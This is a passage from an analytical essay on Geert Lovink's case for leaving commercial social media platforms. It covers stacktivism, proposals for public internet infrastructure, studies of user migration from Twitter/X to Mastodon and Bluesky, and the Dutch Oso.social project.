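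Lovink's *Principles of Stacktivism* (2020) calls on activists to work on several of these layers at once. The word probably goes back to a 2013 meeting in London. Lovink contrasts stacktivism with hacktivism, in which people write code to break into computer systems and bring about tangible change. Stacktivists would connect that kind of work with protocol design, interface design, community wifi and the committees that set technical standards. Niels ten Oever, the researcher who thought networks do best underground, told Lovink that the layered model had kept engineers working in isolation, and that they stayed out of trouble as long as they delivered what the layers above and below required. Stacktivism, he said, "works across the stack".

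Lovink takes the larger idea from the American design theorist Benjamin Bratton, whose book *The Stack* treats all the world's computing as one planetary machine with six layers: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. Lovink admires the ambition and recommends the book as a toolbox. His main complaint is that the model lacks "the society layer". It has a place for users but none for citizens or groups with conflicting interests, so nobody in it can fight over who owns the machine. He also thinks Brexit and Trump made Bratton's global engineer obsolete in the year the book appeared, because governments were starting to divide the internet into regional blocs.

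Stacktivism is persuasive as a diagnosis because it explains why a better app is rarely enough, but it remains a sketch as a form of activism. Lovink describes no campaign that has worked across the layers, and he concedes that "Not everyone is a stacktivist". Few people have all the skills it requires, so it would depend on organisations that he mostly leaves to the future.

### What a public internet would require

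In the essay's abstract, Lovink asks who could rebuild the internet as a "decentralized, federated, public infrastructure". These three qualities can occur separately. A service can be federated while all its servers stand in one company's data centres, and a state could run a public network that is completely centralised. His demands, which he makes in the book's conclusion and in interviews, are spread over the layers:

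| Layer | What Lovink wants |
|---|---|
| Cables and data centres | Social ownership, with new public data centres or servers in villages, neighbourhoods and schools |
| Protocols and standards | Google, Facebook and other companies out of the bodies that set them |
| Applications | Federated services, and non-commercial software in public education |
| Interfaces | Groups based on affinity instead of profiles, and no notifications |

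The bottom layer, made up of servers and data centres, is the hardest to reclaim. Lovink writes that a federated web will never develop inside Amazon's cloud. He quotes a *Politico* report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 69 per cent of Europe's cloud market, against 2 per cent for Deutsche Telekom, the largest European provider. He calls the debate over what should replace them urgent, but is unsure whether to put servers back into neighbourhoods, which he thinks may be a romantic idea, or to socialise the large data centres that already exist. Local servers need thousands of competent volunteers or employees, while a public data centre concentrates power in whoever runs it.

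The Amsterdam research institute Waag has gone further with its "public stack", a collection of open and fair alternatives for the different layers. Lovink likes Waag's approach of identifying and replacing broken layers, but objects that it does not explain how to impose such a design on companies with no interest in change, or how to win over a tired and largely indifferent public.

Even a complete set of decentralised technologies might not be enough. Francesca Musiani, a researcher on internet governance in Paris, told Lovink that decentralisation had become "an objective in and of itself", with little attention to its effects. People assume too readily that a decentralised protocol will produce decentralised politics and economics. She cited Phil Agre's remark that architecture is politics but no substitute for politics. Google's power over independent mailing lists supports her argument.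 A public internet would therefore need rules about who moderates, who pays, and how large a server may become.

### Paying for alternatives

The essay on crypto-art adds a second warning about decentralisation and a partial answer to the question of money. Artists were selling digital works as non-fungible tokens, unique blockchain records of who owns an image. Between February and April 2021, the ten most expensive images in one collection, CryptoPunks, sold for $1.46 million to $7.57 million each. In *Crypto Art Annotations*, an English version of part of the essay, Lovink argues that hoarding currency in the hope of a higher price and paying artists a living wage are "inherently incompatible". The supposedly direct sale also depends on a wallet, a currency, cloud services and a marketplace, each of which may charge a fee.

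Lovink told the editor Alex Estorick in *Geert Lovink on the New State of Crypto Art* (2021) that artists need a simple payment system more than they need a marketplace. It should run directly between people on public standards, outside the control of companies and states. The book's conclusion mentions one candidate, Ruben Brave's "Money over IP", which would make payment an internet protocol that anyone can use without a fee. Such a protocol could help people pay for services now funded by advertising. But it would only transfer money, and Lovink does not estimate what a public internet would cost or how many users would pay for one.

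### The roadmap

Lovink ends the book with what he calls a five-year plan in six steps. The publisher's summary, reproduced by InCom-UAB, accurately reports the first four: the exodus movement, the break-ups, the public infrastructure and the removal of certain corporations from governance bodies. It leaves out the fifth, on where to put the servers of a federated web, and the sixth, on alliances between regions as the global internet divides. It also makes the plan sound more advanced than it is, since Lovink speaks only of preparations for public infrastructure and says that "we" have not got very far. He names Black Lives Matter and Extinction Rebellion as models for the exodus movement and, though he helped found the nettime mailing list, says that old-fashioned mailing lists no longer work.

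Lovink would remove the companies from bodies such as the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, and ICANN, which coordinates its domain names. He argues that their supposedly neutral engineers hold real political power there and block structural change. This would be hard to do at the IETF, where engineers take part as individuals. With no corporate members to expel, it would have to bar people because of their employer. Its standards are also voluntary, so an excluded Google could ignore them in its browser and on its servers, and most users would follow Google without noticing.

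A more basic problem is that only a state can force Google to break up, yet Lovink rejected regulation partly because states lack the will to dismantle platforms. He says that campaigns to break up the monopolies have legal aspects but are different from demands for regulation. Even so, the plan is consistent only if the exodus movement first becomes strong enough to change what governments are willing to do.

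In the fourth step, Lovink also makes the smaller demand that public education replace Google and Microsoft products with open-source, non-commercial ones. This does not have to wait for such a movement. As with Zoom, a single school board or university could make the decision for all its students and staff.

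## Reception, attempts to leave and Lovink's later position

The book drew more interviews than reviews. The press list of its publisher, Valiz, includes a podcast conversation on New Books Network, an interview by Jeroen Junte on the Dutch site Design Digger, and a review in the magazine *Gonzo (circus)*. The publisher's page for Lovink's German edition lists three more reviews, in the design magazine *PAGE*, by Peter Dahms on his own website, and by the media scholar Bernhard Dotzler in the monthly *Merkur*. This is limited coverage for the seventh volume of a well-known series. The most developed objections to Lovink's argument come from his correspondents, from Vinsel and from Muldoon, who were not reviewing this book.

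The most favourable assessment is in the Internet Society's *Social media should be like drinking water*, an interview from autumn 2022. The interviewer calls the book "a real page-turner" and praises its one-liners, such as "Quitting is a strength, not a weakness". But the Internet Society took the piece from a research centre at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, where Lovink worked, so it is hardly an independent review. The blurb on the New Books Network page for Lovink promises "core elements of a general theory of platform culture", but the interviewer's description is closer to what the book is like to read.

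### A platform like drinking water

In Junte's headline, Lovink asks for a regulated social media platform as widely available as drinking water, which is surprising because the book dismisses regulation. In the English interview, he puts alternatives ahead of regulation: "we need to regulate existing platforms, or better still: create alternatives". He asks why a free and accessible social media platform should not count as a basic need, organised collectively like energy and water. Municipalities and provinces own the Dutch drinking water companies, so to a Dutch reader the comparison suggests public provision more than rules for private firms. That reading fits the book's demand for public infrastructure.

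Lovink's position in the interview is harder to reconcile with the book's demand to abolish the platform. He would keep what is useful about the existing services, such as quick contact, and let users decide together how the new ones work and perhaps buy and sell there. This is close to Muldoon's proposal, which Lovink had dismissed in a sentence. When the interviewer quotes the book's line that we need protocols instead of platforms and asks whether that is the solution, Lovink replies that "there isn't just one solution". He is sure, however, that the change will not start with the government in The Hague.

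### From Twitter to Mastodon

Elon Musk announced his purchase of Twitter on 25 April 2022, the month the book came out, and completed it in late October. Some users then campaigned for a collective move to the federated service Mastodon, the closest thing yet to the exodus Lovink had called for. Mastodon was also the service favoured by the Varia circle, which he had held up as an example.

Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras (2025), in *Straddling Two Platforms*, studied 19,919 people who gave a Mastodon address on their Twitter profiles. About three quarters of them had registered between 27 October and 22 November 2022. Highly active academics, scientists and journalists led the campaign, but most people kept using both services. Those who joined Mastodon after the takeover averaged about 15 links to one another on Twitter, but only 9 on Mastodon. An algorithm that detects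 clusters of connected users found 278 communities among them on Twitter and 1,141 on Mastodon. The sample comes from Twitter profiles, so it leaves out anyone who had already deleted their account.

An earlier study, *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), did count deletions, and found that 2.26 per cent of the users who migrated had left Twitter completely. The newcomers also concentrated on large servers, with 96 per cent of users on the largest quarter of Mastodon's servers. Lovink had described the same concentration on the early web. It occurred on Mastodon even though no one owns the protocol, although the smaller servers attracted users who were more active.

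Many of those who moved did not stay active. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) reports that 69 per cent of migrated users were still active after one month, 55 per cent after three and 45 per cent after six. Almost a year after the takeover, more than 95 per cent of the accounts still existed, but only 27.5 per cent had been active in the previous month. The researchers found it encouraging that almost half were still active after six months, and for a volunteer-run service it probably is. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) is more pessimistic. It classes 1,895 scholars as one-time visitors, active for at most 39 days, and reports that even those who persisted gained few followers.

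In this case, people often stopped using the alternative to Facebook. Lovink had expected them to leave Facebook itself, by abandoning apps and forgetting passwords.

*Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon* (2023) compared users who remained on Mastodon with those who did not. Being active and talking to people on many different servers were strongly associated with staying. Users who campaigned with hashtags such as #TwitterExodus were no more likely to stay than anyone else. This is awkward for a programme that begins with an exodus movement, because the people who are good at calling on others to leave may not be the ones who make the new platform worth staying on.

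### From X to Bluesky

Bluesky, a similar service built on an open protocol, attracted far more people than Mastodon. It grew from 3 million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to more than 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). Bluesky is an American company backed by venture capital, and most of its users have their accounts on its own servers. The larger migration therefore went to a service that is closer than Mastodon to a platform in Lovink's sense.

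*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this move. The researchers used software to match 276,431 academics who had been on Twitter, by then renamed X, with Bluesky accounts created up to December 2024, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on people who announced their move. By their count, 18 per cent of the academics opened a Bluesky account, from 13 per cent in medicine and health to 31 per cent in the arts and humanities. Those who posted about politics were more likely to move. Academics are an unusual group, and the researchers chose them partly because they use their real names and are easy to trace.

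Connected people may join a service in the same week because they are following one another or because they are reacting to the same news. To separate these explanations, Quelle and colleagues studied what happened after a Brazilian court suspended X throughout the country on 30 August 2024. About 7 per cent of the Brazilian academics opened Bluesky accounts within 30 days, compared with 0.37 per cent across the whole network. Among academics outside Brazil, whom the order did not affect directly, the researchers compared those who had many Brazilian contacts with those who had few or none. They also matched users whose contacts had just moved with similar users whose contacts had not. A person's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move, then returned to normal within a week.

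One contact was usually enough to have this effect. The ten friends in the earlier example needed four to go first, but that example assumed that nobody uses both services. If Anna can open an account on the new service and keep the old one, she loses 2 points for upkeep instead of 19. Quelle and colleagues think academics opened a second account as a precaution against whatever the owner of X might do next.

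Anna would still lose a lot by closing her old account, however. She has 17 points on the old service as long as all her friends still have accounts there, and using only the new service would not be better for her until seven of the other nine had joined it. A second account makes joining easier but removes much of the pressure on everyone else to follow.

The figures on departures fit this. By early 2025, 18.6 per cent of the academics who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who had not. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) tracked people who announced on X that they were leaving, and found that only about 20 per cent stopped posting there altogether.

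These data give more support to Lovink's other route out of the platforms, forgetting about them. Among the academics who never opened a Bluesky account, 31.4 per cent were inactive on X by early 2025, compared with 17.9 per cent of those who had opened one. The inactive academics without Bluesky accounts make up about a quarter of the whole sample, more than the number who moved to Bluesky. Some of them may have stopped using X long before Musk took over, and the figures don't show where they went instead.

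The study also weakens his claim that writers and academics with large followings are too locked in to imagine a life elsewhere. Users with more followers, more posts and a more central position on Twitter were the most likely to open a Bluesky account. They could imagine life on another platform, but most did not want to give up their Twitter audience for it.

Lovink's claim about timing is the best supported. He said in the January 2026 interview that people will leave together only during a period of shock, and in both migrations sign-ups came in bursts after events such as Musk's purchase and the Brazilian ban. The largest wave of academics came after the American election of November 2024. But a shock is not sufficient, since more than nine in ten Brazilian academics did not open a Bluesky account within the month even with X blocked.

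People who quickly found their old contacts on Bluesky stayed longer and were more active, by about 10 per cent or more on the main measures. Quelle and colleagues conclude that interoperability, which would make it easier to rebuild a network elsewhere, could help new services survive. A law can require interoperability, so the finding is a point in favour of the regulation that Lovink had set aside.

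### Oso.social

Oso.social is a Dutch attempt to provide a service with a public-interest owner, which Bluesky lacks. It comes from Waag Futurelab, the Amsterdam institute whose "public stack" Lovink admired, though he doubted that it could win over a tired public. Waag opened Oso on 23 October 2026 at a party during Dutch Design Week, with performers whose accounts Meta had removed or restricted. The service is in a public test phase, and Waag expects a beta version in January 2027.

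Oso looks roughly like Twitter. Sander van der Waal, Waag's strategy director, told NPO Radio 1 in *Nieuw Nederlands social platform als tegenwicht tegen big tech* that the timeline would carry posts from news organisations such as NU.nl and De Correspondent, and would encourage people to click through to those sites instead of holding their attention. Oso uses the AT Protocol, the open standard that Bluesky runs on. According to *Waag is building open socials with oso.social*, a user's posts and followers are stored on a European server, but the user can move them to another server without losing them. Members can also reach people on Bluesky and other services that use the protocol, and Waag is building bridges to Mastodon's protocol.

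This design avoids the worst of the ten friends' problem. Someone who joins Oso already has people to connect with if her friends are on Bluesky, but the design doesn't help her if they are all on Instagram.

Waag says that no single party on such a network can ban anyone from all of it, but Oso still depends on others at several layers of the stack. According to a sceptical report in Netkwesties, *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech*, it rents its hosting from Hetzner, a private German company, and relies on Bluesky's labelling service to detect illegal posts until its own moderation is ready.

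Most of Waag's funding is public. Netkwesties reports that the institute received €4.4 million in subsidies in 2025, up from €3.6 million the year before, although this covers all of its work, not just Oso. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs also helps to fund a related project with media organisations, described in *Moving from big tech to public technology*, so the Dutch government has contributed slightly more than Lovink predicted. Waag also asks the public for donations. It is still unclear who would pay for moderators and servers if millions of people joined.

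Waag's launch statement gives no user numbers. Netkwesties reports that the newspaper *Trouw* is testing the service with about 150 readers. The blogger Frank Meeuwsen, an early member, wrote in *Nu ook op oso.social* (2026) that someone had already taken his first name as a username. He kept his Mastodon account when he joined and did not know how active he would be. Many people in the migration studies started the same way.

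Dutch attempts to build alternatives have been discouraging. Netkwesties reports that the developers of PubHubs, an alternative platform, spent five years on privacy technology for which there has been hardly any demand. Hyves, which Lovink describes as a ghost town, recently reopened and grew quickly, but its growth then slowed. Waag Futurelab's *Public Nodes* acknowledges that adoption of Mastodon and similar platforms remains "limited".

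Waag's best idea may be to recruit institutions before individuals. In July 2025, it brought news organisations together at the Amsterdam mayor's residence, where they pledged to shift from big tech to public technology. *Open Socials*, Waag's account of the programme, reports that a year later De Correspondent, Follow the Money, *de Volkskrant* and *NRC* had begun their own initiatives. A newspaper can start publishing on a new service with one decision, much as a university can drop Zoom. But its readers decide for themselves whether to follow, and the newspaper has little reason to close its Instagram account while they still use Instagram.

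### From reclaiming the internet to dismantling platforms

In the drinking water interview, Lovink said that restructuring the internet was "thankfully not an impossible task", but that it had to happen before it was too late. Within weeks he was much gloomier. In *Extinction Internet*, his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam in November 2022, he considered whether the internet might partly disappear. He mainly meant the end of a period in which people could still speculate about a different internet or adapt to the one they had, and less the severing of cables. He still called for an exodus, but a five-year plan to reclaim the internet makes less sense if the time for alternatives has passed.

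The growth of Bluesky and the work on Oso suggest that Lovink gave up on alternatives too early. But most people who tried one kept their old accounts, so events since the lecture have not justified the optimism of the interview either.

Lovink also became more tentative about why people would leave. When Wangerin (2024), in *On Twitter, Musk and the Need for European Social Media Sovereignty*, asked why he was convinced that people would turn away from the internet, he said only that boredom might or might not drive them off social media. He also refused to call four hours a day on TikTok "internet addiction", although the book had insisted that addiction was real. Boredom was already in the book as the quieter of its two ways out, and the example of the silent academics on X seems to support that one.

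*Platform Brutality* (2025) calls for dismantling the platform principle. Lovink had already given this answer to Muldoon in 2022, but it is now his main demand, and it rules out the well-run public platform he had described to his interviewer. If most people who leave one platform simply add another, this harder line has some merit, because changing the owner or the supplier would not be enough.

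It is less clear what would count as dismantling the principle. If the principle is that a single owner sets the rules for everyone, Oso and the protocol under it are a step towards dismantling it, because users can take their accounts elsewhere. If it also includes profiles, follower counts and a timeline, Oso reproduces it. Lovink's dislike of profiles and likes suggests the second reading, which would rule out nearly every service that people have moved to.

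In June 2026, Lovink gave a farewell interview to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *HvA afscheidsinterview met Geert Lovink* (2026), he asks whether social media are media at all, and whether people should take back the word "media" and reinvent it. He thinks the emphasis on the public character of the media is well meant, but wants more room for experiment and independence. This position is closer to the mailing lists, free radio stations and small presses with which he started than to the idea of a service organised like the water supply.
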